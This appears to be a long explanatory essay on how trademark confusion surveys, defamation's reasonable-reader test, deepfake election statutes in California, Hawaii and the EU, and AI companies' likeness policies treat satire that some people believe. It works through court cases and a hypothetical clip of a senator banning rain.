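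In the **Squirt** format, respondents see or hear both brands and say whether they come from the same company or different ones. The format is named after *Squirtco v. Seven-Up Company* (1980), a dispute between the makers of the soft drinks Squirt and Quirst. About 25% of respondents thought one company made both, and the Eighth Circuit held that this was enough to support an inference of likely confusion.

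The Eveready format depends on respondents' memory, so it works best for famous brands. If few respondents have heard of a brand, few will name it, and the survey may miss confusion among those who do know it. The Squirt format avoids this problem by showing respondents both brands. It fits products that shoppers see close together, on one shelf or in one set of search results. If shoppers would never see the two together, the survey prompts a comparison they would not otherwise make.

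The Eveready format is the better starting point for the rain clip because people would normally see the clip by itself, and most voters in the state would recognise the senator. A Squirt survey might show the clip beside a real press conference, which would make the fake easier to spot than in a feed. To measure factual confusion, though, a researcher would also have to ask respondents what they think the clip shows and whether they think it really happened.

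### Controls and net confusion

Some respondents give the "confused" answer no matter what they see. They may guess, name the biggest company in the market or respond to a hint in the question. To estimate how many do this, the expert randomly assigns some respondents to a control group, which answers the same questions about an item without the disputed feature. Net confusion is the share of the test group that gives the "confused" answer minus the share of the control group that does.

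Subtracting the control group's rate can make a large difference. In a 2009 case that Diamond and colleagues cite, 51.9% of the test group gave the confused answer, but so did 26.5% of the control group. Net confusion was 25.4 percentage points, about half the test group's rate.

Suppose an expert divides 800 people equally between a test group and a control group. In the test group, 72 people (18%) are confused, compared with 24 (6%) in the control group.

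Net confusion = 18% − 6% = 12 percentage points

Another sample of the same size would probably give a slightly different result. The standard error measures how much the difference tends to vary by chance:

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 400 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 400) ≈ 0.0226, or 2.26 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.4 points, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 7.6 to 16.4 points. If the expert repeated the survey many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. With only 100 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 3 to 21 points, and a judge could learn little from it.

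The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, not for errors caused by a leading question or by surveying the wrong population. Its formula also assumes random sampling, so the interval is approximate when respondents come from a volunteer panel.

The choice of control can matter as much as sample size. Diamond and colleagues advise that the control should share as many features with the test item as possible, except the one being tested. If the control also copies the plaintiff's brand, it may confuse people for the same reason as the test item, and subtracting its confusion rate will then hide real confusion. If it has little in common with the test item, it may correct for little besides guessing.

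A researcher could measure how much the realistic video adds to confusion about the rain ban by comparing it with a control cartoon that has the same script and voice. Measuring how much the cloned voice adds would require a second control with the same pictures and an obviously different voice.

### Surveys in disputes over parody

Ginger Rogers's lawyers relied on a survey of 201 people in *Rogers v. Grimaldi*. Half saw a card with the title *Ginger and Fred*, and the other half saw an advertisement for the film. In total, 38% said yes when asked whether Rogers "had anything to do with this film". That answer is ambiguous, because a film about two Rogers and Astaire impersonators does have something to do with Rogers. Only about 14% of the full sample said in a follow-up question that she was involved in making it. The Second Circuit ruled for the filmmakers without needing to decide whether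 the survey was sound.

In the Eighth Circuit case *Mutual of Omaha Insurance Company v. Novak* (1988), Franklyn Novak had sold about 4,000 T-shirts with the words "Mutant of Omaha" and "Nuclear Holocaust Insurance" and an emaciated version of the insurer's feather-bonneted head. Interviewers showed a shirt to 400 adults in New York, Denver, Chicago and San Francisco, and about 42% said it brought Mutual of Omaha to mind. They then asked whether Mutual "goes along with or does not go along with these tee shirts" to raise awareness of nuclear war. By the majority's count, a quarter of those who had thought of Mutual said it did, about 10% of the whole sample.

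The trial judge admitted that "goes along" might be ambiguous but still found the survey credible. The Eighth Circuit upheld the decision, although the majority said it might have decided differently if it had considered the question afresh.

Judge Heaney dissented, objecting that the question told people what the shirt was about, including some who had not noticed any message about nuclear war. He thought the count should include only people who understood the message without help and still believed Mutual sponsored the shirt, and that the survey could not show how many there were. He also pointed out that nearly all of Novak's customers lived around Omaha, where nobody had conducted interviews. Heaney reported that 12% of those who had mentioned Mutual said it went along with the shirts, while the majority's figure was 25%.

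The survey in the Eighth Circuit's *Anheuser-Busch, Inc. v. Balducci Publications* (1994) shows how much the answer can depend on the question. *Snicker*, a humour magazine, had printed a mock advertisement for "Michelob Oily" on its back cover after an oil spill in a river that supplied the brewer's water. It showed a can of Michelob Dry pouring oil onto a fish. Interviewers in St. Louis shopping malls showed the parody to 200 people who drank or bought beer, with these results:

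| Response to the parody | Share |
|---|---|
| Its creators had to get permission to use the Michelob name | 58% |
| They needed permission for the symbols and logos | 56% |
| It was a real Anheuser-Busch advertisement | 6% |
| Did not see it as satirical | 75% |
| Saw nothing to suggest it was an editorial | 45% |
| Noticed the small disclaimer | 3.5% |
| It suggested that Michelob was or had been contaminated with oil | 55% |
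| Less likely to buy Michelob in future | 22% |

Only 6% of respondents thought the parody was a real Anheuser-Busch advertisement, but more than nine times as many thought its creators had needed permission. The Eighth Circuit relied on both figures and presumed that many people in the larger group also believed the magazine had obtained permission. The answers do not show this, because a person can think that the law requires permission and also think that a humour magazine went ahead without it. Asking directly whether Anheuser-Busch had approved the parody would have produced more useful evidence.

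The trial judge did not object to the survey's design but wanted stronger proof of confusion because the parody was editorial comment. The appeals court rejected that higher standard and ruled for the brewer, awarding the one dollar in damages it had requested.

A further 101 people saw a real Michelob Dry advertisement. This group could not serve as an ordinary control, because anyone who said the advertisement came from Anheuser-Busch was right. The court reported no net figure. A mock advertisement that did not copy the brewer's artwork would have better shown how many people were guessing.

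Three-quarters of respondents did not see the parody as satirical, yet hardly any took it for a real advertisement. People who miss the satire may still realise that the supposed author did not write it. The most relevant figure for political satire is probably the 55% who thought the parody suggested contamination, because it concerns a claim about the world, although recognising a suggestion is different from believing it. The court used the 55% figure when it considered tarnishment, and treated the 6% and 58% as evidence of confusion.

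VIP Products, the company behind Bad Spaniels, had earlier sold a dog toy called "Buttwiper" that imitated a Budweiser bottle. The survey in *Anheuser-Busch, Inc. v. VIP Products, LLC* (E.D. Mo. 2008) was more careful than the earlier ones. Interviewers in nine malls questioned 327 adults who were likely to buy a dog toy within six months. Each person could look for as long as they liked at either the Buttwiper toy or a control with a different name, colour scheme and label. The interviewers told them not to guess and removed the toy before asking questions.

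The questions broadly followed the Eveready format. Interviewers asked which company "makes or puts out" the toy, what else that company sells and whether it has a business connection with another company. Net confusion was 30.3%, which included both people who thought the brewer made the toy and people who thought it had approved the toy or had some affiliation with it. Finnegan's *Incontestable* (2008) reports that the court granted a preliminary injunction against VIP. The court cited the Mutant of Omaha and Michelob Oily cases as examples of parody failing to overcome survey evidence.

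Jack Daniel's had a similar figure in its case over the Bad Spaniels toy, where its survey put confusion at about 29%. The Arizona trial court ruled for Jack Daniel's in 2018 but found no likelihood of confusion in 2025. Between the two rulings, the Supreme Court changed the legal framework, and Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to warn judges about surveys in parody cases, because respondents may wrongly believe that every parody needs permission. One respondent in the Jack Daniel's survey was sure that the toy's maker must have gotten permission.

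### How much confusion is enough

Lawyers often treat net confusion of 15% or more as support for a claim, and anything below 10% as evidence against it. Courts have not followed this rule of thumb consistently:

| Share confused | Dispute | Court's response |
|---|---|---|
| 6% on source, 58% on the need for permission | Michelob Oily | Likely confusion |
| 7.6% | *Henri's Food v. Kraft* (1983) | Weighed against confusion |
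| About 10% | Mutant of Omaha | Supported likely confusion |
| About 14% | *Ginger and Fred* | Free expression outweighed the risk |
| 15% | *James Burrough v. Sign of Beefeater* (1976) | Supported likely confusion |
| About 25% | Squirt and Quirst | Supported likely confusion |
| About 29% | Bad Spaniels | Infringement in 2018; no likely confusion in 2025 |
| 30.3% net | Buttwiper | Preliminary injunction |
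| 39% | *Gateway v. Companion Products* (2004) | Adequate evidence of actual confusion |

Courts have good reasons not to set a fixed cut-off. The legal standard is an appreciable number of confused people, and 8% of a national market is many buyers. The percentages also measure different things, because some are net of a control and others may not be, and a question about permission usually yields a higher percentage than a question about who made the product. If a court announced a threshold of 15%, each side's experts would have a strong reason to choose wording and controls that put the result above or below it, whichever helped their client.

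Courts also treat a survey as only one factor. A judge may accept a lower rate of confusion as sufficient when the marks are nearly identical and the defendant meant to deceive, or tolerate a higher rate to protect an artistic work. Someone who adopted 15% as the limit for believable satire would copy a number that courts developed while weighing other factors.

### Criticisms of confusion surveys

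One side in a lawsuit pays for most trademark surveys. The expert running the survey knows which result the client wants, and a party does not have to present a survey that hurts its case. The surveys that reach a judge may therefore overstate the case for the side that paid for them.

Courts have some protection against poor surveys. The other side can examine the questions, the raw answers and the reasons for excluding any respondents, and can hire its own expert to repeat the analysis. Some judges also draw conclusions from the lack of a survey, especially when the plaintiff could have afforded one. Judges can also comment on a survey before it begins. In one advertising case, the judge encouraged both sides to submit their plans, and the plaintiff changed its design in response. These measures make poor surveys easier to detect, but they do not reveal how many unfavourable surveys the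 parties withheld.

Sotomayor's concern that people may misunderstand the law is harder to answer. If people think every parody needs a licence, they will assume that the parodies they see are licensed. A court that treats this assumption as confusion may then require licences, which would make the mistaken belief true.

A shopper who assumes that Budweiser approved a dog toy has a false belief about Budweiser, so the confusion is arguably real whatever its cause. But the belief comes partly from a misunderstanding of the law, and an ordinary control may not remove it. The control in the Buttwiper survey had a different name and label, which gave respondents no reason to think about permission to use the Budweiser brand, so subtracting the control group's result would have left that source of confusion in the net figure. Follow-up questions help more, because an expert can separate respondents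 who say that the label looks like Budweiser's from those who say that the toy's maker must have needed permission.

This problem is smaller for factual confusion, because people can say whether a senator really did what a satirical clip claims without having an opinion about licensing. The problem would return if a researcher asked whether the senator had authorised the clip, since some people may assume that anyone who clones a politician's voice needs consent.

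Critics also object that surveys make people pay more attention than they normally would. A respondent looks at one item knowing that questions will follow, while someone in a shop or scrolling on a phone may barely glance at it. The extra attention could lower the confusion rate by helping respondents notice a disclaimer or a joke, but the questions could raise it by prompting them to imagine a business connection they would never have considered.

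Experts can reduce the problem by copying ordinary conditions more closely, for example by limiting the viewing time or placing the item among others. They cannot remove it entirely, because people have to see something before they can answer questions about it. Even a realistic survey estimates only the share of viewers who would be confused, not how many people will see the item, which matters a great deal for a clip that could reach fifty people or five million.

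Courts rely on surveys less often than their reputation suggests. In Beebe's sample of 331 trademark opinions, only 65 discussed survey evidence. Judges accepted the survey in 34 of these and ruled for the side it favoured in 24, or 7% of the sample. However, a convincing survey may lead a defendant to settle before a judge rules.

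## How courts and statutes judge satire of politicians that some people believed

Politicians who sue over satire in the United States usually claim defamation, which is a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation. Courts decide these cases with a **reasonable-reader test** rather than a survey of the public. The judge or jury considers how a sensible person would read the whole work in context. If that person could not understand it as stating actual facts, the claim fails, even if some real readers believed it.

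In *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004), Justice Jefferson took the test from *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), in which the real Miss Wyoming sued Penthouse over a story about a fictional one. She lost because the story described physically impossible events that no reader could have taken as fact. The *Pring* court added that calling a work "fiction" or "humor" does not settle the question.

### The parody of Jerry Falwell

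In November 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock advertisement for Campari liqueur. In the real advertisements, celebrities talked suggestively about their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. In *Hustler*'s version, the television preacher Jerry Falwell recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print at the foot of the page not to take it seriously.

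The jury in *Hustler v. Falwell* rejected Falwell's defamation claim because it found that nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 1988. It held that a public figure cannot recover for the distress a parody causes without also proving a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Spite does not count as actual malice, so *Hustler*'s publisher won even though he had testified that he wanted to "assassinate" Falwell's integrity.

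Falwell argued that the parody was too outrageous to deserve protection. The Court replied that an outrageousness standard would let jurors punish speech they disliked. Trademark tarnishment law takes the opposite approach, since an unpleasant association can be enough for liability. However, because of the jury's finding, the Court did not have to consider readers who had believed the parody.

### The jailed six-year-old

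*New Times v. Isaacks* did involve such readers. In October 1999 Judge Darlene Whitten of Denton County, Texas, ordered a thirteen-year-old boy detained after he wrote a Halloween story about shooting a teacher and two classmates. The story, a school assignment, had earned him full marks. He spent five days in a juvenile facility before District Attorney Bruce Isaacks declined to prosecute.

Two weeks later the *Dallas Observer*, an alternative weekly, ran an invented news story in which Whitten jailed a six-year-old for her book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. In the story, officers shackled the girl's ankles after learning that she had once sprayed a boy with pineapple juice.

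Some people believed the satirical story at issue in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks*. In its earlier ruling in the case, the Texas Court of Appeals, Second District, described complaints on the newspaper's website that called for both officials' dismissal. Readers and journalists also contacted the two directly to call their conduct "sickening" and "stupid". According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a radio host and a university newspaper also treated the story as true.

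Whitten and Isaacks sued for libel. The trial judge and the Court of Appeals both thought that a jury should decide whether the article could fool a reasonable reader. The Texas Supreme Court disagreed and ended the case. The two appeals courts used much the same test, but they interpreted the article's features in opposite ways:

| Feature of the article | Court of Appeals | Texas Supreme Court |
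|---|---|---|
| Printed under "News" | Made it credible | The paper also ran opinion and satire there |
| Mentioned the real arrest | Made it believable | Showed that it was commentary on a known controversy |
| Quoted real officials | They were the people a reporter would quote | The quotations were absurd, such as a judge calling for "panic and overreaction" |
| Photograph of a little girl | Added realism | The caption asked whether handcuffs came that small |
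| No disclaimer | Left readers without notice | A disclaimer would have helped, but it is only one signal among many |

The Supreme Court also relied on clues that the Court of Appeals had found unpersuasive, including a religious group called God Fearing Opponents of Freedom, or GOOF. Jefferson thought that court had underestimated the reasonable reader, who is "no dullard" and puts such clues together. The officials objected that many people read only the first few paragraphs of a news story. Jefferson answered that someone who forms an opinion from a sentence or two is not a reasonable reader.

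He accepted that satire will inevitably mislead some actual readers, but he ruled out counting them. He quoted a California decision under which a court should not answer the question by "taking a poll of readers", although a judge in a trademark case might have asked for such a poll.

The officials also had to prove actual malice. Under a literal reading of that requirement, every satirist would be acting with actual malice, because satirists know that the quotations they invent are false. The court therefore asked instead whether the publisher knew, or recklessly disregarded, that people could reasonably interpret the article as stating actual facts.

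The *Observer*'s staff had good evidence on this point. They had discussed whether to write a prank that would fool readers, and chose instead to write a story outrageous enough for readers to recognize as a joke. When some readers believed it anyway, the editor changed the online heading to "satire" and answered each query. The Court of Appeals had treated the late label as a sign of malice, but the Supreme Court treated it as a sign of good faith. The Supreme Court's rule is better because counting a correction against publishers gives them a reason not to make one.

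### The book recall that never happened

*Esquire*'s Politics Blog published a satirical post about a book arguing that Barack Obama was not eligible to be president. The post appeared a day after WND Books released the book and three weeks after Obama released his long-form birth certificate. It falsely reported that the book's publisher, Joseph Farah, was recalling and pulping all 200,000 copies and had admitted that the book now contained inaccuracies. About ninety minutes later, *Esquire* added an update explaining that the post was satire.

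Farah and the book's author, Jerome Corsi, sued for more than $100 million. They alleged that news organisations had called for confirmation, buyers had asked for refunds and bookshops had begun taking the book off their shelves. If so, the satire had done commercial damage because people believed it.

The plaintiffs in *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* lost before any trial. Judge Rogers (2013) wrote that the test is whether the satire could mislead a hypothetical reasonable reader "after time for reflection", giving more weight to a reader's considered view than to a first reaction.

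Her imagined reader followed the Politics Blog, knew about the birth certificate dispute and had seen the magazine's earlier satire, such as "Sex Tips from Donald Rumsfeld". Such a reader would have found it inconceivable that Farah, a leader of the campaign against Obama's eligibility, had changed his mind overnight. There were other clues:

- an earlier book by Corsi, invented for the post, about a moon-landing cover-up;
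- an anonymous source at the publisher who swore freely;
- a siren graphic borrowed from the Drudge Report, a website known for sensational news.

Farah himself had called the post a "poorly executed parody" on the day it appeared.

Rogers judged the post by the audience *Esquire* had addressed. That choice mattered a great deal, because it meant she did not have to consider a bookseller who saw only the headline, or heard about the recall from a customer, and so would have had few of these clues. In the example of a senator who bans rain, the same approach would protect a video posted on a well-known comedy channel, even if most of its viewers later saw it elsewhere.

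Rogers pointed out that people have long misread satire. Daniel Defoe's anonymous pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* mocked religious persecution, and the church establishment he was ridiculing welcomed it at first. The misreading arguably improved the satire by revealing what Defoe's targets would endorse. A rule that judged satire by how many people believed it would treat that misreading only as a harm.

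Farah and Corsi also sued under the Lanham Act, alleging that the post had caused confusion about their book. This claim failed because *Esquire* was not selling or promoting a competing book. Judge Rogers noted that every federal appeals court to consider the question had limited the provisions they relied on to commercial speech. The plaintiffs therefore never got to use the refunds and empty shelves, which might have been useful evidence in a trademark case.

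### A fake police page and The Onion's brief

Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that looked like the official page of the police department in Parma, Ohio. It advertised, among other things, an event at which paedophiles could receive honorary police commissions. The page had about 100 followers. Some thought it was very funny and others wondered if it was real. A handful of people called the police station, and their calls took up a total of twelve minutes.

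The Parma police department posted a warning about Novak's fake page, and he copied the warning onto that page. He also deleted comments explaining that the page was fake, because he thought they spoiled the joke. Police then arrested him under an Ohio law against using a computer to disrupt police operations. He spent four days in jail before a jury acquitted him, according to Midpage's summary of *Anthony Novak v. City of Parma* (2022).

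Novak sued the city and two officers, who argued that he had meant to mislead the public. In the first appeal, *Anthony Novak v. City of Parma* (2019), Judge Thapar rejected the idea that a few people's confusion could determine whether the page was parody, writing that the law does not use a "most gullible person on Facebook" standard. He left open, for a later stage of the case, whether a reasonable reader would have taken the posts as fact.

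That decision never came, because in 2022 the same court ruled that the officers had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they break clearly established law. Reason reports that Thapar now cited the deleted comments and the copied warning as grounds for doubting that the page was parody. Lexipol's *Faceplant on Facebook Farce?* quotes the court's explanation that officers are immune if they "reasonably pick one side or the other" where judges could disagree. A flexible test can therefore protect satirists in principle but still give them little protection against arrest.

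The Onion, a satirical newspaper, filed a brief in October 2022 asking the Supreme Court to hear Novak's case. It argued that parody works by imitating a serious form closely enough to fool readers briefly, after which they notice the absurdity and see how the form had persuaded them. A label at the top, it argued, keeps readers from being fooled and removes most of the comedy. The Onion illustrated this by writing the brief as a parody of a legal brief. It also argued that courts should not hold the lack of a disclaimer against a satirist, because reasonable readers do not need one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023.

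This account fits written parody well, because readers control the pace and can usually see the next paragraph. It fits a realistic clip less well, because someone who scrolls past the senator's announcement after four seconds sees the first step of the joke but not the second. Even so, a requirement to label everything would be hard to justify, since it would also cover cartoons and articles that people immediately recognize as satire.

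### California's law and the Harris video

Some legislators have made an observer's mistake part of the legal test in deepfake statutes. The best-known example began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a fake campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her own candidacy. Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label, and his post drew more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. According to Legal Insurrection's *California's "Deepfake" Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025), the dispute gave new urgency to two bills before the state legislature.

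Newsom signed both in September 2024. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him explaining that AI must not "undermine the public's trust through disinformation". One of them, AB 2839, banned "materially deceptive" election content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. It defined such content as digitally made or altered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The government and anyone who received the content could sue.

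Satirists could avoid liability by labelling their work as manipulated for satire or parody. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls in *Kohls v. Bonta*, says that legislators replaced a full exception for satire with the labelling rule.

Kohls sued, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined the case. A federal judge blocked the law provisionally in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional on 29 August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. Its example was a set of robocalls in 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. But the state also had to use the least restrictive means, and the court found several problems:

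- **One-sidedness.** The law covered fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one.
- **Vagueness.** A fake speech favouring open borders might please a candidate's supporters and repel other voters, so nobody could predict whether it would harm the candidate.
- **Narrower options.** California could have targeted lies about when and where to vote, allowed only injured candidates to sue, or relied on fact-checking and crowdsourced notes.

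The state argued that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' work, because parody is not presented as an authentic record. But it had argued earlier that a voter could have concluded the Harris video was real. When the judge asked at the hearing whether the law covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position.

The court decided that the law did cover it, partly because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for authentic ones. This is hard to reconcile with the defamation cases, where readers also believed the stories in the *Observer* and *Esquire* but judges said it did not matter. The wording of the statute explains part of the difference. A defamation court considers whether a work, taken as a whole, states a fact, while AB 2839 concerned whether media appeared to be an authentic record. The court read the statute to cover content that seemed authentic in even one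 respect. On that reading, the rain clip could break the law because the voice sounds real, even if no sensible viewer would believe the ban was real.

The court also rejected the labelling rule. The required text was so large that it would have filled the whole screen on many videos, and the court wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size requirement, but the court replied that the remaining rule would require labels on satire and not on humourless fakes, which are arguably more harmful. A smaller label required on all realistic fakes would therefore avoid some of the court's objections. But the court also held that any government order to add words to political satire is subject to the strictest level of constitutional review.

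The First Amendment limits governments, not private firms, so an AI company may label every cloned voice without violating anyone's constitutional rights. But a label weakens the joke just as much when a company requires it, so companies still have a reason to keep labels small and use them only on work that needs them.

The injunction protects only the plaintiffs named in the case. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where Dorney filed a brief supporting the satirists on 18 March 2026 (*Brief of Professor Jordan Dorney as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees*, 2026). The companion law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported. The same judge struck it down in August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025).

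### Hawaii and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to distribute "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. Distributors could avoid liability by including a disclaimer. The plaintiffs' lawyers said legislators had rejected requests to exempt parody and satire (The Washington Times, 2026).

The Babylon Bee sued in Hawaii too, and Judge Shanlyn Park held the law unconstitutional on 30 January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). She blocked it permanently, as Calvert (2026) explains in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*. The state settled in May 2026, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Lawsuit Challenging Anti-Free-Speech Law in Hawaii* (2026). Like California, Hawaii had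 made liability depend on a risk of harm to a candidate. Nearly all political satire carries that risk, and most of it is intended to harm the candidate.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law signed in May 2025, is much narrower. It bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made "digital forgeries". To count as a forgery, an image must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" when a reasonable person views it as a whole. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove reported images within 48 hours.

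The dispute over parody mainly concerns removal. The criminal ban does not apply to depictions of adults that are a matter of public concern, but the removal procedure has neither that exception nor an express one for satire. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms, given two days to act, would delete lawful material, including political satire, after false or malicious reports. Supporters could answer that satirists have many ways to mock a politician without a realistic sexual image.

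The supporters have the stronger argument about what the law should forbid, but the critics have the stronger one about how platforms are likely to apply it. The "reasonable person" wording also suits sexual deepfakes poorly, because they harm people even when nobody is confused. Someone might argue that a visible parody label takes such an image outside the definition.

### Evident satire in the European Union

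Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets a lighter labelling duty for evidently satirical deepfakes. It lets the maker disclose the use of AI in a way "that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A satirist might put the disclosure in the opening titles, the closing credits or the description under a video.

A discreet notice answers much of the complaint about killing the joke, since nobody has to cover the senator's face with a warning. But it is easy to lose. A credit at the end of the rain clip disappears when someone posts only the first ten seconds.

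The lighter duty also depends on the satire being evident, so the clips that people are most likely to believe get the full duty. California's rule instead required every satirist whose work it covered to use the same large label, however obvious the joke. The European approach is more sensible, but makers have to predict what viewers will find evident. If regulators judge this by the satire's foreseeable audience, as the European Commission does in deciding what counts as a deepfake, a clip that is bound to spread beyond its first audience will be less likely to qualify for the lighter duty than it would have been under the approach in *Farah*.

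These deepfake rules cover images, audio and video. Article 50(4) requires disclosure of AI-generated text only when someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, disclosure isn't required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A mock article about banning rain would usually not need disclosure, even though text can also cause factual confusion.

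### Judging readers and counting them

Suppose the rain article appears on a satirical website, and a well-run survey finds that 12% of the state's voters believe it, after subtracting the control group's rate. A trademark lawyer would consider that result borderline and worth arguing about. A judge in a defamation case would probably ignore the survey, read the article, note the website's reputation and the absurdity of the ban, and dismiss the claim.

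A survey samples the public as it is, including people who skim, whereas the reasonable reader test assumes someone who finishes the article, follows the news and stops to think. Judges can also consider a magazine's history and a controversy from the month before, while survey respondents have only what they already know and what the researcher shows them.

The person suing has to prove the case under either method, but the practical burden on the satirist differs. *Esquire* won on the basis of the complaint and some published articles. Rogers explained that long and expensive litigation can defeat the purpose of free-speech protection even when the speaker wins. A satirist facing a survey might have to pay for a second survey to rebut it. AB 2839 would have burdened satirists before any lawsuit began, because they had to label their work or risk being sued by any viewer.

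The best argument for the reasonable-reader test is that it prevents a credulous minority from suppressing satire. Confusion among about 10% of people surveyed was enough to support the insurer's case against the "Mutant of Omaha" T-shirts. If 10% were enough in politics, very little deadpan satire would survive, and writers would have to make their jokes broader to avoid liability. Belief also depends on what people already think of the target. Voters who despise a senator may believe almost anything about him, so counting believers could give the least protection to satire of the most distrusted politicians. Writers can also apply the reasonable-reader test before publishing, without commissioning a survey.

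The best argument for counting how many people believed the satire is that judges are guessing. The *Isaacks* courts read the same article and disagreed about nearly every clue in it. Judges may also picture the reasonable reader as someone like themselves, who is well educated, follows politics and reads to the end. If 60% of viewers believed the rain clip, it would be strange to call them all unreasonable, but a judge who refuses to look at polls would never learn the figure. A survey could also test the clues one at a time, for example by showing some readers the *Observer*'s article without GOOF.

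Courts came to rely on context largely in cases about printed magazines, where the clues stayed with the joke. *Esquire*'s readers could scroll down to the swearing source and the moon-landing book. But someone who receives ten seconds of the rain clip from a friend cannot consider the parts that were cut. Researchers can measure how much this matters by giving one group the whole work and plenty of time, as courts assume, and showing another group the clip as reposted. If few people in the first group believe it but many in the second do, the joke is clear enough but depends on context that viewers may never see.

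## What AI companies' and platforms' written policies say about satirical depictions

Under their own written rules, AI companies and online platforms decide far more cases involving satire than judges do. Few of these rules mention satire, so satirists usually have to work out from provisions on likeness, impersonation and elections whether a joke is allowed.

The rules differ mainly in what triggers them. Some depend on whether the person depicted consented, and others on how realistic the work is, whether its maker intends to deceive, whether it could confuse people, whether it lacks a label, or whether it is aimed at voters. A joke allowed by one rule can therefore violate another. The date of a rule also matters because companies revise their policies often. The changelog of OpenAI's usage policies lists 14 revisions between February 2021 and October 2026.

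### OpenAI's confusion rule

OpenAI's ban on using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" is the closest thing to a trademark test in any major developer's policy. A customer breaks it only if the person did not consent and the result could confuse people. The rule therefore allows a caricature that nobody could mistake for a photograph, even without permission. It also allows a clone of a senator's voice that the senator has approved, no matter how many people it fools.

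The word "could" sets a lower bar than trademark law, which requires probable confusion. Read literally, the rule would cover almost any realistic joke, since somebody could always take it seriously. Source confusion alone, such as thinking a senator's office commissioned an obvious cartoon, probably falls outside the rule.

OpenAI's policy lists "photorealistic image or voice" as examples of a likeness but does not define the term. The article about the rain ban contains neither, so it probably falls outside the likeness rule even if many readers believe it. Separate bans on defamation, deceit and impersonation might still apply, but the policy does not define those terms or explain how they apply to jokes.

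OpenAI's 2023 policy required products that simulated another person to have that person's explicit consent or a clear label reading "simulated" or "parody". Chatbots depicting historical public figures were exempt. The current policy, effective from 20 November 2026, does not use the words "parody" or "satire". This helps makers of obvious satire, who no longer need a label, but makers of realistic satire can no longer rely on a label to comply. The policy's wording on likeness has not changed since at least November 2025.

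### Consent and the depiction of public figures

OpenAI's guidance on pictures relies much more on consent. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated on 22 July, forbids users to edit an image or video of a real person without that person's explicit consent. It also states that the image model can often depict a public figure from a written description. A user could therefore type a request for a picture of the senator confiscating umbrellas, but could not upload a press photograph and add the umbrellas. The two pictures might look equally real and be equally likely to confuse viewers, but the rule treats them differently because of how the user made them.

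Public figures can use a form to tell OpenAI that they do not want its model to depict them. The guidance does not explain whether OpenAI grants every request or treats a serving politician differently from a singer. If it granted them all, any politician could opt out of being drawn, even in cartoons that confuse nobody, and the effect would be close to that of the right of publicity.

The same guidance bars users from misleading others with generated images and counts "taking steps to obscure or hide the use of AI" as a violation. This particularly affects deadpan satirists, who would break the rule by cropping out a watermark because it spoils the joke. Anthony Novak similarly damaged his own case by deleting comments that revealed that his police page was fake.

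OpenAI adopted its strictest consent rules for Sora, the video app it launched in September 2025. MPR News (2025) reported that users soon made realistic videos of people who had died, including Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams. Other videos depicted Martin Luther King Jr., and one showed him swearing during his most famous speech.

In mid-October 2025, OpenAI stopped Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. The company acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but concluded that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos*, 2025). *OpenAI Halts Sora MLK Videos* (Ticong, 2025) describes the measure as a pause while the company strengthened its safeguards for historical figures.

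OpenAI's stated objection was that the videos were disrespectful, which is closer to a complaint of trademark tarnishment than of confusion. Most American viewers know the speech and would recognise the swearing as invented. There are good reasons to spare a murdered man's children from such videos, but the principle OpenAI announced covers all public figures, and most satire of politicians is disrespectful. Jerry Falwell sought similar control over *Hustler*'s parody, and the Supreme Court refused it.

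Performers also put pressure on OpenAI. On 20 October the company issued a joint statement on voice and likeness with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agency representatives, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Users had made deepfakes of Cranston without his consent or payment. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had restricted videos of public figures only after an outcry from estates and the union. A consent rule suits actors because they earn their living from their faces and voices. Politicians have a weaker claim to such control because voters need to be able to criticise them.

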